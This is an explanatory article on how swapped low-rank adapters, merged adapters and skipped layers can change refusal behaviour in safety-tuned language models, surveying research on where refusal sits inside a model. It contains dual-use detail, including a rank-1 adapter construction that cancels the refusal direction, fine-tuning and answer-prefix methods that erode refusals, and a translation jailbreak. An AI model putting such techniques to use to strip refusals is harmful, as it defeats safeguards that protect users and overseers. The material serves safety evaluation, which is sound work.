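# How swapped adapters and skipped layers change the safety behaviour of language models

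## What it means for a model's safety behaviour to survive a change

Developers train a safety-tuned language model to refuse harmful requests, such as help with a fraud, and to answer harmless ones. They test those refusals before releasing the model. Operators, the companies or people who run the model for users, often change it slightly after that. They may attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights (learned numbers) that suits the model to one task, and swap it for another between requests. They may also run fewer of the model's layers to reduce the cost of each answer. Neither change alters the original weights that the developer trained and tested. Researchers can measure whether the refusals survive these changes, but a careless measurement can give a badly wrong answer.

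### How a transformer builds its answer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stack as a running sum, in which every layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. They call the running total the residual stream; a plainer term is internal state. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) still describes it as a single state that layers update by addition.

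Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then works on each token by itself. After the last layer a final step converts the state into a probability for every possible next token, the model picks one, and the process repeats with the new token appended. Engineers call the processing of the prompt prefill and the token-by-token generation decoding. For any one token, then:

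final state = starting list + what layer 1 added + what layer 2 added + … + what the last layer added

The state has the same length at every layer, so the model can still produce text when an operator skips a layer. But each layer computes its contribution from the state it receives. Dropping layer 12, or altering what it adds, changes the input to every later layer, so the final state changes by more than layer 12's own contribution. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components erase information written by earlier layers. If so, skipping a layer may remove information or leave in place information that the layer would have erased. Their detailed analysis covered toy models of at most two layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96, so this account can guide reasoning but does not predict how any particular model will behave.

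### Refusal and how to count it

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it gets. Developers add safety training afterwards, commonly by fine-tuning the model on human or AI preferences between possible answers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write that this often gives a model "refusal mechanisms", by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. They distinguish these from defences outside the model, such as filters on its input and output. An operator can keep an external filter running while changing the model, but can't keep a refusal mechanism running separately, because it uses the same layers as tasks such as translation and arithmetic.

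*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) sorts answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes answers that decline and then help anyway. For example, a model might warn a traveller that "killing time" is dangerous, then suggest things to do before the flight. Experiments on altered models mostly record only whether the model refused, then count the refusals.

Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that receive real help. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues call it exaggerated safety, and they illustrate it with a Llama 2 model that lectured a user about illegal substances in reply to a question about where to buy a can of coke. The refusal gap, which Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, use as a main measure, puts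 both refusal rates into one number:

refusal gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones hardly tells the two kinds apart, and its gap is only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A model that refuses 85% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a gap of 0.80, even though it refuses fewer harmful requests. When Azizi and colleagues gave a small model standard refusal training and ran it at a quarter of its normal depth, it refused 98.3% of harmful prompts but also 86.5% of harmless ones, for a gap of 0.118. Small gaps are also hard to distinguish from zero. With 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the numbers Azizi and colleagues started with, sampling error alone puts the 0.05 gap in the first example anywhere between roughly 0 and 0.10.

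Models with the same gap can refuse very different shares of harmful requests. The gap is zero both for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 45% of harmless ones has a gap of 0.50, and so does a model that refuses 50% and 0%, but the second lets through ten times as many harmful requests. Harmful compliance therefore needs to be reported alongside the gap. It can't be calculated from the refusal rate, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be evasive, off topic or too garbled to help anyone. One model that Azizi and colleagues ran at full depth refused 87.3% of harmful prompts and helped with 3.8%, so at least 8.9% of its answers did neither.

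A model's safety behaviour survives a change if harmful compliance has not risen, and the refusal gap has not fallen, by more than chance would explain. Both must be measured on the same prompts and with the same scoring before and after the change. The model must also still be able to answer ordinary questions. Otherwise, a model that produced only gibberish would pass on harmful compliance, because its output would be useless for causing harm.

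### Test prompts and judges

The same few sets of prompts recur throughout this research. Several of these sets include jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded to get around a refusal.

- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, holds 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text and 110 with an image, ranging from cybercrime to copyright violation.
- AdvBench holds 520 harmful instructions that a language model wrote. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among them.
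- For JailbreakBench, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, paired 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so that a model cannot do well by reacting to the topic alone.
- WildJailbreak, which *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced, has 262,000 prompts with answers: direct requests and elaborate jailbreaks, each in a harmful version and an innocent look-alike. It serves for training as well as testing.
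- StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, has 313 forbidden prompts whose answers a grader can check against facts.
- XSTest, from Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe near-copies ("kill a Python process" beside "kill a person").

These sets overlap. Chao and colleagues took 18% of their harmful behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so the same result on all three is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Results also depend on the choice of set. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) found that Meta's unaltered Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 4.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 21.9% of those in WildJailbreak.

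Researchers then have to label each answer. With thousands of answers, they usually use a judge model, a second language model that receives the request and the answer and returns a label. Azizi and colleagues use Qwen3Guard, and Li and Harris use WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute Ai2. An older shortcut searches each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a success for the attacker.

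Phrase matching is a poor way to judge answers. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and answers. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, and a Llama-3-70B model with a purpose-written prompt agreed 90.7% of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases by phrase matching, but in only 2.7% when a Qwen3 model graded the answers for specific and convincing content. On one of their three target models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed had only translated the request back into English. The grading rule came from Souly and colleagues, who designed it for this problem. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer scores the average of how specific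 and how convincing it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Mazeika and colleagues found that the point at which the tester cuts the answers off can also shift success rates by up to 30% under phrase matching.

The reliability of the judge models is less settled. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), a second judge re-scored 140 answers and agreed with the original judge in 94.9% of cases on whether the model had complied. That is reassuring, but both judges could make the same mistakes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe financial advice and better at spotting overt harms such as violence. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found them unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from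 the one they had learned in training. Operators with unusual rules therefore cannot assume that a judge will apply those rules when told to.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's answers do worse on another's because the wording differs. This is a problem for research on altered models, since an adapter or a missing layer can change how a model writes as well as what it agrees to do. It is therefore unwise to compare rates across papers that use different judges, and the "unsafe-response rate" that Li and Harris report from WildGuard is not the same quantity as the harmful compliance that Azizi and colleagues report. Comparing rates before and after a change within one paper is more reliable, provided the judge is as accurate on the altered model's text as on the original's.

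### Adding weights, skipping layers, removing layers

Adding weights means attaching an adapter, nearly always a low-rank one, which applies a compact correction to some of the model's weight matrices. The original model's weights, called the backbone, stay frozen, so detaching the adapter restores the original model. Every layer still runs, but some add something different to the running sum.

Changing which layers run removes terms from the sum. The operator can stop at an intermediate layer and produce the next token from there (early exit), or bypass individual layers but still run later ones (layer skipping). A few models apply the same block of layers several times, and the operator can run fewer repetitions.

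Depth pruning permanently removes layers before the model is deployed. Li and Harris include two such methods in their comparisons: ShortGPT, which deletes layers, and LaCo, which merges them. Both cut a 32-layer model to 24 layers.

These categories overlap in real systems. SafeDepth skips layers, but it also adds a small adapter to replace each skipped layer and a router that decides what to run for each token. If an operator skips the same eight layers for every token and puts nothing in their place, the output is identical to that of a model with those layers pruned, because the arithmetic is the same. However, the skipped layers are still in memory, ready for the next request, and the operator can truthfully claim to be serving the weights that the developer tested.

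### The argument from unchanged weights

That truthful claim invites an inference, which runs as follows when spelled out:

1. The developer tuned the backbone to refuse harmful requests, and tests confirmed that it does.
2. Swapping adapters or skipping layers leaves the backbone's weights intact.
3. Whether the model refuses depends only on those weights.
4. Therefore the model's safety behaviour is intact.

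Someone who changes a model and decides not to test its safety again is assuming that its safety behaviour survived the change, though few people would explicitly defend that assumption. Azizi and colleagues build their study around an operator who reduces a model's depth to meet a cost target, then checks the quality of its answers but not their safety. They don't document a real case of this, but they point out that safety evaluations report one number per model, measured at full depth.

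The argument is valid, so a doubter has to reject a premise. The claim about tuning and testing is only as good as the test prompts and the judge, but that doubt hangs over the original model as much as over the altered one. The claim about intact weights is simply true of the cases it names. Li and Harris keep the backbone frozen throughout, and Azizi and colleagues change only how many times the model applies its weights. (It is false of depth pruning, which the argument therefore never covered.)

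Experiments on altered models test the remaining premise, premise 3, that refusal depends only on the backbone's weights. Taken literally, this is too strong, because refusals also depend on the prompt, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 fully refused 38% of their safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it, on the same weights. In practice, operators need only the weaker premise that, for the same prompts, whatever an adapter adds or a skipped layer would have added is too small, or has too little to do with refusing, to change harmful compliance or the refusal gap. That could hold for one adapter and fail for another, or hold for skipping layer 30 and fail for skipping layer 12. Whether it holds depends largely on which layers produce a refusal.

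## Where refusal sits inside a model

If refusals came from a few known layers, an operator could tell in advance which adapters and skipped layers would put refusals at risk. Researchers have looked for such layers by comparing internal states and moving weights between models. Their findings agree fairly well for one or two models of about 8 billion parameters, but much less well for other models.

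### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the internal state at every layer, at the tokens that follow the user's message. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the message ends and the answer begins. For each layer and token position they subtracted one average from the other:

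refusal direction = average state on harmful instructions − average state on harmless instructions

The result is a vector with as many numbers as the state. It points from the typical harmless state towards the typical harmful one. The researchers kept the candidate with the strongest effect on refusals, and refusal depended heavily on it in every model they tested. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses the method on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over refused and answered prompts.

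Later work has cast doubt on the claim that a single direction controls refusal. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differ but share a common core. Refusals on safety grounds resemble each other more than they resemble refusals made because the model lacks an ability. A change to the model could therefore weaken one kind of refusal more than another, and a test of only one kind could miss this.

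The best refusal direction came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B but layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. The layer where researchers find a direction also may not be the layer that produces it. In Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues took the direction from the state entering layer 12 (counting from 0), which is the sum of everything that layers 0 to 11 have added. Finding the direction there shows that the signal exists by that point, but not which of those layers produced it.

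### Safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers at which a model begins to treat harmful and harmless questions differently. They compared the model's states at the last prompt token using cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point the same way. In the first few layers, a harmful and a harmless question were as similar as two harmless ones. From some middle layer onwards, the mixed pairs grew less similar than the harmless pairs. This gap was absent in the pretrained versions of three of their four models, so they attribute it to safety training. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the same kind of comparison, in which the gap also opened in the middle layers.

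To find the edges of the band, Li and colleagues multiplied the weights of a run of layers by a factor such as 1.2, then counted refusals on 721 harmless questions that contain dangerous-sounding verbs. They measured over-refusal because the models already refused nearly every harmful question, which left little room for improvement. The run with the largest effect was layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini, which all have 32 layers. In gemma-2b, which has 18 layers, it was layers 6–11.

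Their fine-tuning experiment is more directly relevant to adapters. Training all of Llama-3's weights on 1,000 harmless examples raised the share of AdvBench requests it did not refuse from 5.8% to 44.4%. Freezing layers 6–12 during the same training limited the share to 9.6%. The share was 59.4% when they froze layers 0–5 instead and 37.3% when they froze layers 13–31, so the protection came specifically from freezing layers 6–12.

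### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model might refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful, or because something about the wording triggers a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They examined the model's internal state at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template.

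When a model went on to answer a harmful request, its internal state resembled its state for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but its state for other answered requests at the end of the template. The state thus mainly reflects harmfulness at the end of the instruction and the decision to refuse at the end of the template. Leaving out the template tokens also lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, which fits the idea that the decision forms at those tokens.

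The models were then asked whether a prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless prompt pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This suggests that the two directions carry different information.

The separation matters for altered models because a model can keep one signal even after it stops refusing. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. The refusal signal also changed little, which is puzzling if that signal drives refusals. Perhaps the fine-tuning changed how later layers use the refusal signal, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

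### Moving safety-tuned weights into an untuned model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested which weights carry refusal. They copied some of the weights from a safety-tuned model into a matching model without that tuning, then counted the resulting refusals. They used two pairs of models, RealSafe-R1-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers) and saferlhf_ultra_sft with Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers).

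For each of three benchmarks, the experiment used up to 30 harmful prompts that the tuned model refused and the untuned model answered. The untuned model therefore starts at about 0 refusals and the tuned one at about 30. The experiment compared attention weights with MLP weights (MLP, or multilayer perceptron, means the feed-forward network in each layer), and also moved whole halves of the network. The table gives refusals out of 30.

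| Weights moved | Qwen pair: TwinPrompt | Qwen pair: SGXSTest | Qwen pair: AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | Llama pair: SGXSTest | Llama pair: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

MLP weights brought at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every column. In a check with 100 harmful prompts on the Qwen pair, MLP weights brought 61 refusals and attention weights brought 8. This is the study's firmest result, but MLP weights far outnumber attention weights in both architectures, so part of the difference may come from moving more of the model. MLP weights also brought more over-refusal, with 33 of 100 harmless prompts refused, compared with 2 for attention weights.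 A similar filter had selected harmless prompts on which the two models disagreed, so these figures aren't ordinary over-refusal rates.

Next, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. Starting from the untuned model, they added one block at a time, each time choosing the one that increased refusals the most. They ran this search for each pair on each benchmark, and layers 8–11 came first in all six searches.

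The margins behind that result are small. In four of the searches, the winning block led by a single prompt out of 30 (7 against 6, 10 against 9, 2 against 1, and 1 against 0). In both SGXSTest searches, layers 8–11 tied with other blocks and won on the tie-break, which counted safe answers that weren't explicit refusals. Four narrow wins for the same block are hard to attribute to luck alone. But in the 100-prompt check, layers 8–11 produced 13 refusals and layers 20–23 produced 11, a difference well within sampling error. When the researchers instead moved all the weights of five consecutive layers, they got 8 refusals out of 100 whether the layers came from the start, the middle or the end of the network.

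The effects of the blocks are also not additive. In the Llama pair on TwinPrompt, moving the eight blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals in total, but moving them together produced 21. In the Qwen pair on the same benchmark, moving six blocks produced 24 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced the count to 19. Five of the six searches contained at least one such drop, and the block responsible varied. One would expect this if each layer's contribution depends on the state it receives from earlier layers.

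### Shallow alignment concerns tokens

Researchers also call safety training "shallow" to mean that it mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer, a sense unrelated to layers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the next-token probabilities of tuned and untuned models along the text of harmful answers and found that the differences were concentrated at the start.

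Whether a model refuses also depends heavily on the first few words of its answer. The untuned Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut that to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. In tuned models, starting an answer with several tokens of harmful content raises the chance of a harmful continuation from near zero to over 50%. This weakness comes from how developers train the models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that raised the average suppression of unsafe text at token positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, measured in log-probabilities.

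Every token in an answer normally passes through every layer. Safety training can therefore be shallow in tokens, mainly affecting the first few tokens of an answer, whichever layers the refusal arises in. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), which also uses "depth" to mean position in the answer, found that a model's state still separates harmful from harmless text far into an answer, if one inserts the template tokens that normally open the model's turn and reads the state at those tokens.

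One experiment by Li and colleagues involves both the opening tokens of a response and the middle layers of the model. They fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on harmless examples whose answers all began "Sure, the answer is:". The share of harmful requests it would answer rose from 0.8% to 87.7%. After training on ordinary harmless examples, the share was 40.0%, but that set was smaller, so the comparison isn't clean. Freezing layers 11–15, in the middle of the model, prevented most of the increase from the "Sure" examples and held the share to 3.3%.

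### How far the localisation holds

The studies agree quite well on Llama-3 8B. The safety layers are 6–12, and the refusal direction comes from the state entering layer 12. Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9 and adding the refusal direction worked best at layer 11. The transplant study's block in the related Llama-3.1-8B is layers 8–11.

Findings for Llama-2 are less consistent. Li and colleagues place its safety layers at 6–14, but Zhao and colleagues see a strong refusal signal only in its later layers. Another study located safety layers by pruning layers and checking whether refusals weakened. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the layers it found in Llama-2-Chat "differ entirely" from theirs. In the transplant table, the first half carried most of the refusals in the Llama pair, while the second half did as well or better in the Qwen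 pair. When Li and colleagues moved layers 16–31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into its pretrained version, the answers became more coherent but no refusals appeared.

The evidence comes from 13 models for the refusal direction, four for safety layers, three for the separate signals and two pairs for the transplants. The middle layers are a reasonable first guess for where refusal sits in a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but a specific range such as layers 8 to 11 does not apply to models in general, least of all to one with 80 layers.

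More fundamentally, these results are a weak basis for predicting the effect of skipping, because transplants and skipping test different properties. A transplant tests whether some weights are sufficient to bring refusals into a model that lacks them. Skipping tests whether a layer is necessary in a model that already refuses, and neither property implies the other. If two blocks can each produce a refusal on their own, both are sufficient but neither is necessary. Conversely, a late layer might turn the refusal signal into the words "I cannot" in both tuned and untuned models, so transplanting it would add nothing but skipping it could ruin every refusal. Skipping also removes everything a layer does, whereas a transplant moves only the changes made by tuning. Of the studies here, the pruning study comes closest to testing necessity, and it is the one that disagrees with the others. Experiments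 that restore individual skipped layers test the effect of skipping more directly.

### What to expect from adapters and from skipping

Adapters change weights, so the freezing and transplant results apply to them fairly directly. An adapter that alters MLP weights in the middle layers should weaken refusals more than one confined to attention weights or to other layers. Even harmless training data could weaken refusals a lot if it teaches the model to start every answer helpfully, because refusals depend heavily on the opening tokens. An adapted model may still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing it.

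Predictions about skipping layers are less certain. Removing middle layers should usually reduce refusals more than removing the same number of late ones, but Llama-2 and the Qwen pair give reason to expect exceptions. Because blocks interact, testing layers one at a time won't reveal the effect of skipping eight together, and skipping fewer layers is not necessarily safer. In recurrent-depth models, the refusal direction settles over successive loops, so a fixed layer number doesn't predict the effect of skipping.

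The effect of skipping layers should also depend on when the skipping starts. Skipping during prefill, or while the model generates its first few tokens, can disturb the harmfulness signal and change whether the model refuses. Starting later should affect refusal less, because a response that begins with a refusal tends to continue refusing.

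## How low-rank adapters are attached, swapped and combined

Much of a layer's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices, which are large grids of learned numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in these matrices. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) instead froze the matrices and trained a small correction to their output. This method, called low-rank adaptation, has become one of the most widely used ways to specialise a language model.

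### The low-rank update

Suppose a layer multiplies an input list x by a weight matrix W, so that its output is Wx. A low-rank adapter adds a second term:

output = Wx + s·BAx

W stays frozen while the developer trains the matrices A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, A compresses the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The rank therefore limits the number of independent directions in which the correction can move the output. Hu and colleagues set the fixed scale s to a chosen constant divided by the rank. They start B at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect.

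A and B each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the developer trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 that full fine-tuning would train. For GPT-3, a rank-4 adapter on two matrices per layer took up 35 MB, while the model itself took up 350 GB. Hu and colleagues calculated that storing 100 such adapters with one backbone takes about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for 100 fully fine-tuned models.

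Developers also choose which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention weights. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes adapting both attention and feed-forward weights as usual, while *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) calls it typical to leave the feed-forward weights unadapted. The choice may matter for safety, because when Zong and colleagues moved weights between models, feed-forward weights transferred many more refusals than attention weights did.

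### Why a small adapter can have a large effect

The 0.78% refers to how many numbers the developer trains, not to how much they can change the output. The product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 grid, and every entry in it can be nonzero. A low rank limits the number of directions in which the adapter can move the output, but not how far.

One direction may be enough to affect refusals. Take a matrix W whose output goes into the model's internal state, and let u be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Set s = 1, B = −u and A = uᵀW, where uᵀ is u written as a row. Then:

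output = Wx − u(uᵀWx)

The subtracted term is the part of Wx that lies along u, so this matrix no longer adds anything to the refusal direction. The correction has rank 1 and takes 8,192 numbers to store, 0.05% as many as the full matrix. Training on an ordinary task isn't meant to produce such an update, but keeping the parameter count low doesn't prevent one.

Hu and colleagues measured low-rank updates to one attention matrix in GPT-3's 48th layer. By the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the matrix had size 61.95 and the rank-4 update had size 6.91. However, in the directions that the update used, the original matrix had size only 0.32, so the update was about 21.5 times as strong there. At rank 64, the factor was only about 1.9. Hu and colleagues suggest that adapters amplify features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise.

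A small adapter can also have a large effect on behaviour. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 scored 40.6% with six worked examples in its prompt. With an adapter of 4.7 million trained weights, about 0.003% of the model's size, it scored 91.7%, slightly above the 89.5% from fine-tuning all 175 billion weights.

### Merged and separate adapters

An operator can add the correction to the weights once, before serving the model:

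W′ = W + s·BA

The merged model has the same size and speed as the original. Alternatively, the server can keep A and B separate and compute the extra term each time. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, so they should refuse the same requests, except where small rounding differences change the output.

An operator can undo a separate adapter by switching it off. To undo a merge, Hu and colleagues propose subtracting the update BA from the merged weights. In theory this recovers the original weights W exactly, but computers store weights with limited precision, so the result is approximate. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding an update of 0.00456 to a weight of 0.998 would give 1.00256, which it would store as 1.00. Subtracting the update would then give 0.99544, stored as 0.995 instead of the original 0.998. Real formats are binary and their errors are usually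 small, so a single merge and subtraction is unlikely to affect refusals. Errors could accumulate over repeated swaps, but reloading the original weights avoids this.

Subtraction also requires the operator to have kept the adapter. PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, has a merging function that does not keep the adapter's weights in memory. The tested weights are therefore intact only while the adapter is separate. Merging changes them, and subtracting the adapter restores them only approximately.

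### Serving many adapters from one backbone

Merging suits an operator with one adapter. With many, each merged version is a full copy of the model, as Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, point out, and requests for different versions can't share any computation. Adding and subtracting updates in place avoids the copies, but then only one adapter can run at a time. Serving systems therefore keep the adapters separate. In Punica, the system that Chen and colleagues built, swapping works as follows:

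1. The server loads the backbone into the memory of a GPU, the processor that runs the model, and keeps it there.
2. A user's request arrives with a prompt and an identifier for one adapter.
3. If that adapter is not yet on the GPU, the server copies its A and B matrices there. From main memory this takes about 2 milliseconds, while generating one token takes about 30.
4. The request joins a batch, a group of requests that the GPU processes together.
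5. At each adapted matrix, the GPU multiplies the whole batch by W, then adds a different correction for each request.
6. When an answer is complete, its request leaves the batch.

For request number i, the fifth step computes:

output i = Wx_i + s_i·B_i A_i x_i

Requests in the same batch can thus use different adapters. Chen and colleagues found almost no difference in speed between batches that shared one adapter and batches that mixed several. Sheng and colleagues extended the approach to thousands of adapters by keeping them all in main memory and fetching only those that the current batch uses. Their system also handles adapters of different ranks in one batch.

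These methods are now ordinary features of serving software. In vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, users select an adapter by putting its name in the request's model field. The server then runs that request alongside requests for the backbone and for other adapters, as vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* documents. Operators of NVIDIA's Dynamo can load and unload adapters without restarting the processes that run the model, according to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*. Modular's server, MAX, has narrower support and accepts only adapters that apply to attention weights in Llama 3 models, according to Modular's *Using LoRA adapters*.

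Some of these features make it harder to know which model a user is getting. A vLLM operator can replace an adapter's weights while the server is running and keep the adapter's name, so a test result filed under that name may describe weights no longer in use. The operator can also apply an adapter to only some of the matrices it was trained for, which produces a model the adapter's developer may never have tested. With an optional plugin, the server looks up unfamiliar adapter names in a local folder or an online repository and loads what it finds. vLLM's developers warn that loading adapters at runtime carries security risks, and advise against it in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment.

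### Hot-swapping in PEFT

PEFT offers a simpler kind of swap, in which a program overwrites one adapter in a loaded model with another adapter. The adapter's name stays the same, and every later request uses the new weights. This is usually faster than deleting one adapter and loading the next, and it avoids recompiling the model if the operator has compiled it for speed.

Hugging Face's *Hotswapping adapters* lists several limits:

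- The function properly supports only LoRA adapters.
- Both adapters must use the same method, so a LoRA adapter can't replace one of another type.
- The new adapter must target the same layers as the old one, or a subset of them. The advice is to load the adapter with the most target layers first.
- If the adapters differ in rank or scale, the operator has to prepare the model before compiling it, and must give the highest rank that any of the adapters will use.

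The guidance on scale is not entirely consistent. The preparation step is partly meant to allow for different scales, but the reference entry for the swapping function still lists different scaling constants as a cause of errors.

The swap needs these conditions to run, but none of them concerns how the model behaves afterwards, so an adapter that weakens refusals can meet them all.

### Why a stored prompt belongs to one adapter

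Switching off an adapter restores the backbone's behaviour only if the server also stops using data it stored while the adapter was active. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which determines how strongly later tokens draw on this one, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Servers store both in the KV cache so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. If two requests begin with the same text, the server can also reuse the keys and values for that text in the second request, which is called prefix caching.

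Cached keys and values can't be reused across adapters because an adapter changes them. For example, an adapter on the key weights changes a token's key from W_K x to (W_K + s·B_K A_K)x. Even a layer without an adapter gets a different input x if the adapter changed an earlier layer. Greenewald and colleagues therefore conclude that switching to an ordinary LoRA adapter requires running the entire prompt through all the layers again. If a server skipped this step, the model would process the prompt with one set of weights and answer with another, a combination that testing each adapter separately would not cover.

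vLLM prevents the mistake by including the adapter's identity in the label of each stored block, as vLLM's *Prefix caching* describes. Identical text under two adapters then gets two labels. Users of Modular's server have to turn prefix caching off before they can use adapters at all.

Recomputing is slow when the prompt is long and the application switches often. An application might write an answer with the backbone, check it with one adapter and estimate its reliability with another. Greenewald and colleagues, at IBM, designed activated LoRA for such cases. A short series of tokens, the invocation sequence, marks the point at which the adapter switches on:

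key of a token before the invocation = W_K x

key of a token from the invocation onwards = (W_K + s·B_K A_K)x

The same rule applies to the values and to the queries, the lists that a token's attention compares with earlier keys. A token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so Greenewald and colleagues could prove that all internal states before the invocation are identical to the backbone's. Any activated adapter can therefore reuse what the backbone stored for the prompt, and the backbone can reuse what an adapter stored before its invocation. The backbone has to reprocess text from the invocation onwards, because the adapter changes the states there.

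*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes a modified version of vLLM that supports activated LoRA and generates a 16-token output up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA. PEFT also includes activated LoRA, but it runs more slowly there. The main drawback is that these adapters sometimes need a higher rank, because they can't change how the model represents the prompt.

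That restriction could help safety, because an adapter invoked after the user's message doesn't change the backbone's harmfulness signal, which Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the instruction. But the adapter may already be active at the template tokens that follow, where the decision to refuse forms, so it could still suppress a refusal.

### Ways of combining adapters

The methods so far give each request one adapter at a time. An operator who wants two skills in the same answer, such as legal vocabulary and a house style, has to combine adapters. The simplest way is to sum their corrections:

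output = Wx + s₁·B₁A₁x + s₂·B₂A₂x

Weighted merging multiplies each correction by a chosen weight first and usually turns the result into a single adapter. Developers do this in two ways that sound alike but give different results. One averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, an option that AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* documents for a library of that name. With two adapters at weight 0.5 each, multiplying out the merged matrices gives:

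(0.5B₁ + 0.5B₂)(0.5A₁ + 0.5A₂) = 0.25B₁A₁ + 0.25B₂A₂ + 0.25B₁A₂ + 0.25B₂A₁

The last two terms pair one adapter's B with the other's A. Neither adapter contained them, so testing each adapter alone does not measure their effect.

The other way is to add the weighted products BA, which creates no mixed terms but raises the rank. Three adapters of rank 16 can produce a sum of rank 48. To get back to rank 16, developers commonly keep only the 16 strongest directions. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Compress then Merge*, observe that adapters with large updates then tend to crowd out those with small ones. An adapter that adds refusals through a small update could lose much of its effect this way. The paper's method instead rescales the updates, finds a set of directions that serves all the adapters, and merges within it. On the paper's vision and language tasks, this worked better than earlier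 ways of producing a single adapter.

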